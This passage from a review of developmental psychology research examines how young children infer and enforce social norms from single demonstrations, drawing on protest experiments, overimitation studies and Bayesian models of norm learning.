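Learning this way also has a practical advantage. As Butler and colleagues point out, guessing that there is a norm does a child little harm if she drops the guess when other people ignore the supposed norm. If she keeps insisting on a rule that nobody follows, she risks a rebuke or even the loss of her playmates. The 2016 experiments can't show whether the children would have dropped their guess, because Max was the only one who ever handled the snail shell differently.

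### Where the rule holds

A child who believes there is a rule still has to work out its scope. In the two-location experiment by Rakoczy and colleagues, one location was set aside for a game, and using a familiar object in the ordinary way there was a mistake. Three-year-olds objected to the ordinary use in that location but not in the other, so they must have let the game's rule override the general one. Two-year-olds did not distinguish between the locations.

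Rules can also depend on what people are doing, even when the place stays the same. Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, had three-year-olds play games in which an object stood for something else. The children protested when a character joined the game and then treated the object as what it really was, but not when she did so without having joined. In a second study, the object had a different pretend identity in each of two games. Children protested when the character performed a pretend action from one game in the other, but accepted the same action in the game where it belonged.

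If joining a game makes its rules binding, leaving should end the obligation. This holds for conventional rules, but moral rules, such as the rule against hurting people, still apply to someone who opts out. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) tested whether 48 three-year-olds understand this difference. A puppet announced either that it was taking part in an activity or that it was opting out, and then kept or broke a rule. The children let a puppet that had opted out ignore a conventional rule, but not a moral one.

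These experiments show that three-year-olds respect a limit once someone has made it plain. They don't show what limits children assume when nobody has mentioned any, as in a single demonstration. The 2011 article lists related gaps. It did not test whether children would draw the same conclusion about other objects of the same kind, in a less structured setting, or from a demonstrator who was another child or came from outside the children's culture.

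### Who has to follow it

Children also enforce some norms differently depending on the violator's group. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds protested against harmful acts whoever committed them, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, even though people usually favor their own group.

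The children may have thought that the game's rules didn't apply to outsiders, or that the rules applied but outsiders couldn't be expected to know them. Protest alone doesn't show which they thought. The combined analysis by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found that older children lean toward applying a new norm to everyone. This is easier to reconcile with the three-year-olds' behavior if they were excusing outsiders for not knowing the rules. But children don't always excuse ignorance, since those in the 2016 experiments corrected Max even though he had slept through the demonstration.

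Children also learn from whether other people agree. Preschoolers often go along with a majority of their peers, sometimes against their own judgment, and may infer that people ought to do what most people do. Hardecker et al. (2023) report that children are less inclined to infer a norm from a majority's behavior when they also see someone dissent.

A child who has seen one demonstration doesn't know what most people do. The first person to handle the objects after her own turn gives her the first evidence of whether others do it the same way. In the protest experiments that person is Max, and a child who corrects him is treating his action as a mistake, when she could have treated it as evidence that there is more than one way to do it.

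Children can also tell a norm from a personal preference by how people talk about what they do. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children, averaging three and a half years old, to help set up a pretend tea party at Duke University. Each child received a blue sticker that made her part of the group. She then chose a plate, a cup, a tea and a snack from four options each. Before she could pick up her choice, someone on a video call recommended one of the less attractive options, such as vegetables instead of donuts. For two of the items, the person stated a norm, such as "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack." For the other two, the person stated a preference, such as "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack."

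Children gave up their own choice for the recommended one in 28 percent of trials with the "we always" wording and in 18 percent with the other wording (p = .02). Only the first rate was higher than expected by chance. For half the children, the person on the screen was a six-year-old girl instead of an adult. Children conformed somewhat less to her (0.71 of 4 trials, against 1.13 for the adult), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08), and the "we always" wording worked better for both speakers. This makes it less likely that the children were only deferring to adults, though an adult host in the room repeated every recommendation, including the girl's.

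The two sentences differ in several ways, and Li and colleagues can't say which of them mattered. One has "we", "always" and a kind of snack, while the other has "I", "today" and one particular snack. "We always use this kind" also only describes what people do, so a child who follows it may think she ought to, or may simply want to be like the others. Protest might have shown which it was, but children objected only 6 percent of the time when a puppet ignored the recommendations at the end. One reason may be that most of the children had just ignored the recommendations themselves. In the 2011 study, too, children who had not copied the adult almost never objected to Max.

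### Other societies and older children

Almost all of this evidence comes from German and American children, so the tendency could result from how adults in those countries raise and teach children. A study of 376 children aged five to eight, from eight small-scale and large-scale societies, provides some evidence against this. Researchers taught the children a new sorting game, and observers then watched another child who seemed to be breaking the rules. Across the societies, observers often stepped in to correct the other child, and did so more than when the other child followed the rules. How much and how they intervened varied between societies.

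Using a real child strengthens this work, because children may correct a clumsy puppet more freely than someone they know. But the researchers had taught the rules explicitly, and the children were at least two years older than those in the stick experiments. The results therefore show that children in very different places enforce arbitrary rules, but not that they infer such rules from one unexplained action. Fewer studies compare how children in different places take up a convention. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on making necklaces in which children in both the United States and Melanesia copied the method more closely when an adult presented it as a convention than when the goal was to make the necklace.

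Older children can also form expectations about a whole community from a brief look at it. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area, online at home. The children first said how many people in their own neighborhood would do things such as recycle or litter, and divided 13 quarters between themselves and an unknown child who lived there. They then watched a slideshow of 11 everyday scenes from an invented "Neighborhood X". Half the children saw people behaving well, for example cleaning graffiti off a wall or returning dropped money. The rest saw the same people in the same settings spraying the graffiti or pocketing the money. Afterward, the children answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided another 13 quarters between themselves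 and a child from there.

Children who saw the bad behavior thought about half the residents would do the antisocial things they were asked about, and only a minority would do the helpful ones. This held even for three behaviors the slideshow had not shown: recycling, carrying groceries for an elderly neighbor and keeping a package meant for someone else. These children also gave less money to a stranger. They gave a median of 5 quarters, compared with 6 among children who had seen the good behavior, and their odds of giving fewer were about 3.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.2). Nothing in the slideshow was about dividing money with a stranger, so the children weren't just copying what they had seen.

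The children generalized what they saw to many other kinds of behavior, but only within Neighborhood X. At the end, they could help the experimenters by turning words into code for as long as they liked. How much they helped did not depend on which slideshow they had seen, though children who thought better of their own neighborhood helped more. Their judgments of how acceptable it is to litter or to keep a library book forever were also much the same before and after the slideshow.

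By the definition of a norm used here, the children mostly learned regularities. They answered questions about what people in Neighborhood X *would* do, not what they should do, and they still thought littering was wrong even though they expected more of it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been stingy because they saw the residents as outsiders or wanted to punish them. The bad slideshow also made children sadder, which might explain their stinginess, but mood no longer predicted giving once the analysis controlled for what they thought the neighbors were like.

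The study could also detect a fall in generosity more easily than a rise. Most of the children came from well-off families, and 72 of the 99 had already given away at least six of their 13 quarters in their own neighborhood. Giving more in a more generous neighborhood would have left those 72 with less than half. Children from a harsher neighborhood might not adjust upward as readily as these children adjusted downward.

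The table sets out what each cue changed. The measures differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Cue | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The adult seems to know the objects | Protest in 62% of tasks, against 28% when he seems to improvise | Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) |
| The adult addresses the child | No detectable change in protest against the first violator | Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011); Butler and colleagues |
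| The adult addresses the child, and a second puppet departs from the action | Rule-based protest in 21% of tasks, against 6% without teaching | Butler and colleagues |
| The place where the act happens | Three-year-olds protest only where the act breaks the game's rule | Rakoczy and colleagues |
| The person has joined the game | Children protest if she has joined, but not if she hasn't | Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello |
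| The person has opted out | Conventional rules stop applying, moral rules don't | Josephs and Rakoczy |
| The violator is an outsider | Children enforce moral rules but not game rules | Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) |
| Someone dissents from the majority | Children are less inclined to see a norm | Hardecker et al. |
| "We always" instead of "I feel like" | Conformity in 28% of trials, against 18% | Li and colleagues |
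| Scenes of bad behavior in a new neighborhood | Lower expectations and less giving there, with no change in helping elsewhere or in views of right and wrong | Schroeder and colleagues |

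## Needless steps and self-made rules that children enforce

The children who corrected Max over the snail shell had seen an action with no obvious purpose. Most of what adults show children does have a purpose, such as getting a toy out of a box, and children often copy even the steps that plainly do nothing to achieve it. Psychologists call this overimitation.

In their review, *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that most experiments on overimitation, the copying of needless steps, use a puzzle box. An adult taps the top of the box three times, then opens a flap and takes out a reward. The tapping does nothing, but children often tap before opening the flap on their turn. In similar experiments, chimpanzees left out the useless step.

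A child who copies a useless step, such as tapping a box, overgeneralizes about norms only if she concludes that people have to tap. She may instead think that the tapping helps to open the box, or she may want to be like the adult.

### Mistaking the step for a cause

*The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) argued that children copy needless steps because they think the steps help. Many devices hide how they work, so a child who assumes that every deliberate action an adult takes on a new object matters will learn quickly and make an occasional mistake. The researchers thought this assumption was automatic and tested that by trying to talk children out of copying.

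One study started with 63 children aged three to five. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar see-through containers, usually with one useless step. For example, he tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions he'd had to do and which were "silly", and praised correct answers. Then he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar object, also largely see-through, and again added a useless step, such as pulling out a red bolt with a wand. He told the child to get the turtle out however she wanted and left the room.

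The published statistics imply that about 95 percent of children who watched the demonstration performed the useless step on the box with the bolt, compared with about 11 percent of those who had not watched it. The gap was smaller but still clear for the other two objects. Children who were best at spotting silly steps copied them just as often as the rest.

The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying reliably declined on only one of the three objects, the box, where it was still four times as common as among children who had never watched. He warned another 29 children beforehand that he might do "something that's silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. This made no reliable difference, but with about 15 children per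 object, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

The best evidence that children were thinking about causes comes from an experiment with an object in two halves. The experimenter did something useless to one half and then got the turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined by a connector, and others saw them separated by a gap. Children copied the useless action more often when the halves were joined (p = .04). When the halves were apart, they did it no more often than children who had not watched the experimenter. Even infants expect that one object has to touch another to move it, so a gap should make the useless action hard to mistake for a cause, but it should not matter to a child who simply likes copying.

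The children also improved on what they copied. One object was a cage that the adult needlessly turned around, sometimes using an awkward handle on top. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the turn, 78 percent found an easier grip.

Apart from the gap, most of these results would also make sense if the children had inferred a rule. A child who believes that pulling the bolt is part of how one opens the box has reason to pull it when nobody is watching. The warning to do only what they had to do doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because children also have to follow rules. The training had used "have to" for physical necessity, but a four-year-old may not distinguish the two senses.

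### Protest after the bell has rung

In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson proposed that overimitation might be a case of norm learning. On this view, children may know that a step they copy has no effect on the result, just as soccer players know that hands would work better than feet.

Here too, protest is more informative than copying. A child who thinks the step is a cause has no reason to object once someone has got the result without it, but a child who thinks it is a rule still does. Kenward's *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012) provided the first such evidence by showing that preschoolers criticized a third party for leaving out a useless step.

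In *Why do children overimitate*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) followed an earlier study with a larger comparison of 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. The children played three games that each had a main apparatus and a separate piece. In one game, the adult turned a clock hand on the separate piece, which had no effect, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. She told half the children that she was going to "ring the bells". The other half first saw the apparatus ring the bell. She then said she would show them something else, called it "daxing", and went through the whole sequence, including the clock hand.

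All the children saw the sequence twice, so this was not quite a single demonstration. Each child then had a turn. While the adult was turned away, a puppet took two turns, one with the useless step and one without it, and got the result both times.

Every child copied the useless step in at least one game. When the puppet left it out, children protested in 29 percent of trials, and about half of them protested at least once. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. In 84 percent of clear protests, children used the vocabulary of rules.

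Protest was more common in the "daxing" version, even when the researchers counted only what children said after the puppet had produced the result. This late protest best distinguishes the explanations, because by then the children had watched the bell ring without the step. The "daxing" group had also seen the bell ring before the adult touched the clock hand. If these children objected only to what was unfamiliar, as Heyes suggests, they should have objected to the puppet's shortcut less than the others did.

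However, the invented name may itself have prompted some of the protests, because a child who has learned that "daxing" includes the clock hand could be correcting the puppet's use of the word, as in the 2008 games. Children who had heard only about ringing the bells also protested, but less.

After each of the puppet's turns, the adult also asked the child whether the puppet had done it "correctly or incorrectly". By the second and third games, this question might have suggested to the child that there was a correct way. The answers support the rule explanation only for the five-year-olds, who called the short version wrong and the full version right more often than chance in both conditions. The three-year-olds did not do so in either condition. Keupp and colleagues suspect that the question was too hard for them, which is reasonable, but then the only evidence for the rule explanation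 in the younger children is their protest.

Children also copied the useless step less after seeing the puppet succeed without it (F(1, 91) = 15.20, p < .001). Some may have thought until then that the step helped produce the result. Others may have decided that both ways were allowed.

In the 2007 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, children stopped copying useless steps when there was a gap between the parts, but Keupp and colleagues put every useless step on a separate piece and children still copied it. The difference may lie in what the adults had told the children. Lyons and colleagues had just praised theirs for calling useless steps silly, which is a fairly strong hint that no rule requires such steps. Those children may then have copied only the steps they could believe caused the result. Keupp and colleagues gave no such hint, so a child could treat the clock hand as part of the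 activity. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both procedures on the same apparatus.

Two other studies make it harder to explain all overimitation as a mistake about causes. In Speidel (2020), preschoolers first copied an efficient two-step way to open a puzzle box from a video. They then watched a four-step version with useless actions and copied those too, although they already knew the shorter way. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, which used familiar objects, 62 percent of children copied a useless step at least once. Afterward, children who had copied a step rated it as more irrational than did those who had left it out.

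### Copying to be like someone

Children might know the step is useless but copy it because they want to please the adult or be like her. Keupp and colleagues cite some supporting work, in which children copied more from a responsive adult, and copied useless steps less when the adult who had performed them was absent.

But people also copy when there is little to gain socially. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. When a member of the public approached, an accomplice posing as a visitor added some useless actions while opening the box. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched repeated every useless action when they tried the box, though nobody had asked them to watch or copy.

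Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether children copy useless steps more from someone they have reason to like. The 89 preschoolers in the study saw one character harm someone and another help. They copied useless steps from both equally, and favored the helper only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Liking may therefore affect which method children choose when they have a choice, without being the reason they copy.

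More recent evidence also gives the social explanation little support, at least for very young children. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* summarizes a study in which children aged 16 to 21 months rarely copied useless steps. When they did, a wish to be like people similar to themselves did not seem to be the reason. Because the children copied so rarely, though, the study provides little evidence about why four-year-olds often copy useless steps.

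The social explanation accounts least well for protest. A child who wants to be like the adult has a reason to turn the clock hand herself, but no reason to object when a puppet doesn't. Keupp and colleagues note that the explanation would also have to assume that the child thinks everyone ought to be like the adult. A child who thinks that already has something close to a norm.

Overimitation need not have a single cause. About half the children in the 2013 study never protested, and they may have copied for any of these reasons. Marin and colleagues argue that differences in method make broad conclusions difficult. Many researchers give the same score to a child who taps once and a child who taps three times, so they can't tell exactly what the child thought she had to do. Studies also differ in what rewards they offer and how the experimenter replies to children's questions, and researchers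 seldom report what else the children said. Marin and colleagues mention one study in which some children tried to correct the adult, which suggests that they saw the extra step as her mistake.

How much people copy also varies across cultures. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that the non-Western groups in earlier studies had a long history of contact with Western cultures. They gave a similar task to Aka hunter-gatherers and their Ngandu neighbors in the Congo Basin, and report variation in how much people copied. This is a reason not to assume that the rates from German and American children hold for all people.

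### Rules that children make up

In all these experiments, the child could suppose that the adult knew something she didn't. Wolf and colleagues removed that possibility by asking 128 five-year-olds to invent their own way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then arrived and played with it differently.

The researchers varied how much the puppets were involved. Some children decided together with the puppets how to play, and then they all played that way. Others, whom the study calls trendsetters, came up with a way on their own, and the group then adopted it. The rest each invented a way to play and played alone. Children protested at similar rates in all three conditions. A second study of 64 three-year-olds also found protest, but at lower rates than among the five-year-olds.

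If norms depend on agreement, it is odd that children who had played alone protested. They had agreed on nothing with anyone, unlike a group that has settled on a way to play and might reasonably be annoyed by a newcomer who ignores it. There was also no custom for the newcomer to learn, only something the child had recently thought of. Playing together was evidently not necessary for protest, but it may have had a modest effect that went unnoticed, because with four versions of the experiment, each group of five-year-olds can't have been much larger than 32.

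The instructions did not appear to affect protest either. The researchers asked some children to create a game with rules and others just to come up with a way to play. If children needed to hear that there were rules, the first group should have protested more. Perhaps they didn't need to hear it because they already treated any settled way of playing as a rule. A skeptic could argue instead that mentioning rules made no difference because the protest had nothing to do with rules, and the children just disliked seeing a change to the way they were used to playing.

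Possessiveness could produce the same result. A child who has invented something may feel that she owns it and can decide how others use it. This is somewhat reasonable, since the inventor of a game does get to set its rules. But the newcomer may not have chosen to play *her* game, and it would help to know whether children still object when he announces that he is making up his own. Three-year-olds let people opt out of an adult's conventional rules, so they might allow this too.

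### When it pays to copy too much

The child who insists on the clock hand and the child who insists on her own invented game both treat one way of doing something as the way others must do it. Neither has any evidence that the people around her care. Trust in adults could explain the first case but not the second, because that child made up the game herself. If a single tendency explains both, it must be broader, such as a readiness to treat the first established way of doing something as the correct one.

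There is a good argument that copying needless steps, at least, can be worthwhile, because copying everything protects a learner who doesn't know which steps matter. Someone learning to cook dried kidney beans can't see that boiling them hard destroys a toxin, and she may become ill if she skips that step to save fuel. Some researchers think children deliberately copy too much at first. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the idea, children assume that every action is somehow relevant, copy them all, and can drop the useless ones later.

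An example with invented numbers shows when this makes sense. Suppose that pulling the bolt takes two seconds, that the box has a one in 20 chance of not opening if the bolt isn't pulled, and that a failed attempt wastes a minute. Skipping the bolt then wastes three seconds on average, more than the two seconds needed to pull it, so the child should pull it. If she can see that the bolt holds nothing, the chance of failure drops to almost zero and she should skip it. She should also skip it if pulling it takes 30 seconds, even if she doesn't know what it does.

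But using the bolt may also be a rule, and people might disapprove if she skips it. She can't learn whether they would by seeing the box open without it. Copying a step she knows is useless can therefore still be sensible, if other people really might mind.

Children only partly follow the first part of this reasoning. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children aged four to seven saw an efficient and an inefficient way to open a box. Only the six- and seven-year-olds copied more when they could not see how the box worked and when they learned that someone had taught the inefficient demonstrator. Younger children, who do much of the copying in these experiments, apparently copy without checking whether copying would help.

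Children also copy needless steps when they stand to lose by it. Keupp and colleagues describe experiments in which Lyons and his coauthors made children compete, so that every useless step wasted time and could lose them the game. The children still performed the steps at high rates. Zhao (2023) found that children copied flexibly overall but gave up significant material rewards to copy when the demonstration made the goal explicit. The chance that a step has a benefit children don't know about justifies such losses only if that benefit is large.

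These experiments measure how much copying everything hurts a child's performance on one task, so they can't show that the habit helps over a whole childhood. It may still help, because the same habit could keep a child from poisoning herself, which matters more than losing a few games in a laboratory. A child left to work things out alone might do no better.

Even if it does, the argument covers only the child's own copying. When she makes other people perform the step, they do the extra work, and the error becomes harder to correct. People can later drop a useless step only if somebody leaves it out and notices that nothing goes wrong. The puppet showed that the clock hand didn't matter by ringing the bell without touching it, yet some of the children told the puppet it had done it wrong.

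## What a learner must assume to get a norm from one demonstration

The children who corrected a puppet over a clock hand or a snail shell were claiming more than they had seen. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much of their confidence could come from one demonstration and how much they must have had already.

### Bayes' rule

Evidence makes a hypothesis more probable if it was more to be expected under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence d, the rule is:

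P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h), the prior, is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(d) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(h | d), the posterior, is the probability the learner should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

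With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with. A learner who thinks there is a 60% chance of a norm gives it odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. She multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a norm divided by its probability if there isn't. If the ratio is 1, her belief doesn't change.

### Ten ways to move an object

The following calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to move an object. If there is no norm, people use each way equally often. If there is a norm, it requires one of the ten ways, and each is equally likely to be the required one. People break the norm 10% of the time, choosing at random among the other nine ways.

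A child now sees a woman push the object with the flat end of a stick. If there is no norm, the chance of seeing this was 10%. If there is a norm, it could have happened in two ways. The chance that the norm requires the flat end and the woman obeys it is 1/10 × 9/10, or 9%. The chance that it requires something else and she breaks it by using the flat end is 9/10 × 1/10 × 1/9, or 1%. These also add up to 10%, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the child has learned nothing about whether a norm exists.

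If there is a norm, she should now think it 90% likely to require the flat end, up from 10%. A child who started out thinking that a norm was 5% likely should therefore give the rule "use the flat end" a probability of 4.5%, and a child who started at 60% should give it 54%. Although both saw the same push, only the second child has reason to think that Max is probably breaking a rule.

Heyes is right that one arbitrary action is no evidence that a norm exists, but a child who was already fairly sure there was one can still learn from that action what the norm is.

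The same calculation gives one reason children protested so much less after "Oops!". A slip can happen whether or not there is a norm, so it gives the child no evidence about whether a norm exists or what it would require. A child who began 60% sure that there was a norm could still be 60% sure after an accident, with 6% on each of the ten possible norms. After a deliberate push, she would put 54% on the demonstrated one.

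Watching a second person changes the odds of a norm much more. After the first push, the next person has about an 81% chance of also using the flat end if there is a norm, compared with 10% if there is none. Seeing the next person use the flat end therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by about 8.1. Seeing them do something else, which has a 19% chance with a norm and a 90% chance without one, multiplies the odds by about 0.21.

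| What the learner has seen | Some norm exists, starting from 5% | The norm requires the flat end | Some norm exists, starting from 60% | The norm requires the flat end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 0.5% | 60% | 6% |
| One person uses the flat end | 5% | 4.5% | 60% | 54% |
| A second person also uses it | 30% | 30% | 92% | 92% |
| Instead, the second person does otherwise | 1% | 0.5% | 24% | 11% |

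### Why Max's method should have worried the child

In the protest experiments, the second person, Max, uses a different method from the woman. A child who started out 60% confident that there was a norm, and who treated Max's turn like anyone else's, should therefore drop to 24%. She has also now seen each method used once, so if there is a norm, it is as likely to require Max's way as the woman's. She should give only an 11% probability to a norm requiring the flat end, and she has no more reason to correct Max than to correct the woman.

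To protest, then, a child must have a high prior that norms are present and must also read Max's action as a violation rather than as evidence against the rule. One good reason to read it that way is that he missed the demonstration. If Max doesn't know the norm, he will pick one of the ten ways at random whether or not the norm exists, so his choice is not evidence for or against it, and her confidence in it stays at 54%.

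It's less clear that sleeping through one push should make Max ignorant of a norm. If everybody handles the object this way, he could have learned it earlier. The child may assume that he hadn't, or she may think that a puppet who has just fumbled some easy tasks is a poor guide to how things are done. She could also trust adults more than puppets. Researchers could test the first two possibilities by having Max handle the objects as though he had used them for years. A child who considers what he knows should then protest less, while one who objects only because his method looks unfamiliar should protest about as much as before.

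A child might object when she only suspects there is a norm, since being wrong about a snail shell would do her very little harm. So the calculation doesn't show that she must think a norm is more likely than not before she speaks up.

### When an odd action is real evidence

The likelihood ratio was exactly 1 because all ten ways were equally good. Suppose instead that one way is awkward and only 2% of people would choose it if there were no norm. A norm is still as likely to require the awkward way as any other, and people who break a norm choose among the remaining ways as they would if there were no norm. The chance of seeing someone use the awkward way is then about 9.2% if there is a norm and 2% if there isn't, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a norm by about 4.6. This raises a prior of 5% to about 19%, nearly all of which is the probability of a norm that requires the awkward way.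 If a second person independently does the same thing, the probability of a norm rises to about 91%, compared with 30% when the ways were equally good.

People's expectations about efficiency could therefore help them notice norms. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* reviews evidence that infants already expect others to reach their goals efficiently, for example by taking the shortest available route. It argues that inefficient actions can become social signals because they make little sense as ways of getting things done. *The direct perception hypothesis* makes a related argument about one-shot norm learning. Information does not usually come labeled as cultural, but a learner can partly tell that an action is cultural when it is clearly both deliberate and unnecessary.

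Children do seem to use this cue. *An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures* describes an experiment by Watson-Jones and colleagues in which children aged three to six watched adults handle blocks and pegs. Some adults put the blocks on particular pegs, while others performed a deliberate sequence that left everything as it was at the start. Children copied more when the sequence was most ritualized and had the least visible goal, and they explained their own behavior by appealing to convention.

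The 19% assumes that people rarely do the awkward thing without a norm, and that norms require awkward things as often as convenient ones. Either assumption could easily be wrong. If a tenth of people would do the awkward thing anyway, out of habit, as a joke or because they wrongly think it helps, it is no better evidence than any of the original ten ways. Someone playing with junk from a trash bag might well be joking. And if norms required the awkward way only 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall back to about 1. One action is evidence of a norm only if norms require that action more often than people do it without one.

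### Telling a norm from a wish

The second person in the example is informative because a norm would apply to both people, whereas a habit or a wish belongs to one. Watching the same woman push the same object again would help much less, since she would also repeat a private habit. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether adults reason this way.

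Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and gave each two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal at a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated how likely it was that a norm existed and that each character wanted the tray returned or the paper dropped. Others estimated how likely each action was, given various combinations of norms and wishes. Tan and Ong put these estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the judgments of about 50 other participants per story, who said what they would conclude after seeing the characters act.

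Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist when someone ignored it, and more likely again when the onlooker objected. They combined both people's behavior into one judgment about a rule that would cover both, as the calculation requires. An objection can be especially useful to a learner because it provides information the original action doesn't.

The researchers compared three ideas about how norms affect people. A norm might affect actions only directly, only by changing what people want, or in both ways. Participants' estimates fit the last idea best. They thought a norm would make people want to return trays more, and would also make someone with no wish to return a tray more likely to do it.

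The predictions from Bayes' rule matched participants' conclusions closely but didn't clearly identify the best model. The model built on the first idea had the highest correlation with participants' judgments in the littering story (r = .93, against .89 and .83 for the others), but the lowest of the three in the tray story (.94, against .97 and .98). A model with wishes and no norms did just as well as that model in the tray story (.94), but worse in the littering story (.77). Going by the questions the researchers list, each correlation covers only about eight average judgments, so differences of a few hundredths mean very little. The correlations can also be high when the predicted probabilities are wrong, as long as they rise and fall with people's answers.

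Tan and Ong also note that many participants were already certain that people should return trays or should not litter before anyone in the story had done anything, so the experiment had trouble detecting whether good behavior made people more confident in a norm. The experiment shows how adults revise their belief in a familiar norm, whereas the child with the stick has to infer one she has never heard of. Tan and Ong recommend testing people in a more alien setting for much the same reason.

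### What exactly is forbidden

A learner who is sure there is a rule may still misunderstand what it forbids. Someone who hears a child scolded for dropping paper could reasonably conclude either that people must not litter or that they must keep the street clean, which would also require them to pick up other people's litter. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) asked why people usually infer the first type of rule, which forbids an action, rather than the second, which requires a good outcome.

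*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* relies on the size principle, which cognitive scientists had already used to explain how children learn words. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each example favors the one that covers fewer cases. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting less than six each time. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence. Similarly, suppose adults only ever scold children for things they have done. A rule about outcomes would also cover letting something happen, so it would be a coincidence that nobody was ever scolded for that. The paper argues that even scant and ambiguous evidence could therefore lead children to the narrower rule, which covers only what people do.

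In the experiments, people saw examples of rule violations and judged which other cases also broke the rule. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the article, people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other actions and outcomes. They extended it to people who failed to prevent an outcome only if the examples included such failures.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 study concluded that a rule was about acts after seeing a single violation in which someone caused the outcome on purpose. The size principle can't easily explain this. Twelve rolls of May's die favor six sides over ten by about 460 to 1, but one roll favors six sides by only 5 to 3. Likewise, if the rule about outcomes covers twice as many violations as the rule about acts, one example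 favors the narrower rule by just 2 to 1. Anyone much more confident than that after one example must already have expected a rule about acts.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn to expect rules to be about acts because most of the rules they come across are, though people might instead be born with that expectation. Having learned many such rules, a person forms what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole class of things is like. In Goodman's example, someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found that each held a single color needs to draw only one marble from the next bag to guess the color of the rest.

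The high prior a child needs to learn from one push could have a similar origin. By age three, a child has often seen adults do something puzzling with a fork, a toothbrush or a hat, and then learned that she was supposed to do it too. She may come to expect a rule behind the next puzzling action. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) propose more broadly that people have an intuitive theory of roles and rules, alongside their ability to reason about other people's minds, and use it to interpret what others do. If young children have such a theory, they would readily look for a rule. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how probable a three-year-old thinks a rule is when a stranger picks up a snail shell.

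*Learning social rules* accepts that narrow readings make sense for arbitrary rules, but objects to the general account because people can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to other cases where the same purpose applies. A child who understands why littering is bad doesn't need an example of someone failing to pick up litter to conclude that this is bad too. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are failures to act, so a full theory also has to explain how people learn wide rules. The first objection has less force for the stick, because its rule has no purpose that a learner could use to work out how far it extends.

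This work is also in tension with the protest experiments. When an adult labels one action as forbidden, a learner can treat everything else as allowed, and May describes evidence that people usually assume an action is permissible unless a rule forbids it. A child who turns a demonstration into a requirement does the reverse, allowing one of the ten ways in the example and forbidding the other nine. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, call assumptions that settle the cases no taught rule covers "closure principles". If the children had assumed that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, they should not have protested, since nobody had forbidden Max's method. Those who protested must have thought that the woman's action had already established a rule.

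### Whom the rule covers

The size principle also applies to the people a rule covers. On its own, it would give an absurd result for the stick, because the narrowest rule that fits the evidence binds only the woman who pushed. A learner who gave every possible rule the same prior would never extend what they saw to anyone else.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, measured how far people extend a rule. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 imaginary creatures, most often divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants learned that the island had rules, then watched a video that picked out four ribbon wearers from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule." Participants were then asked whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

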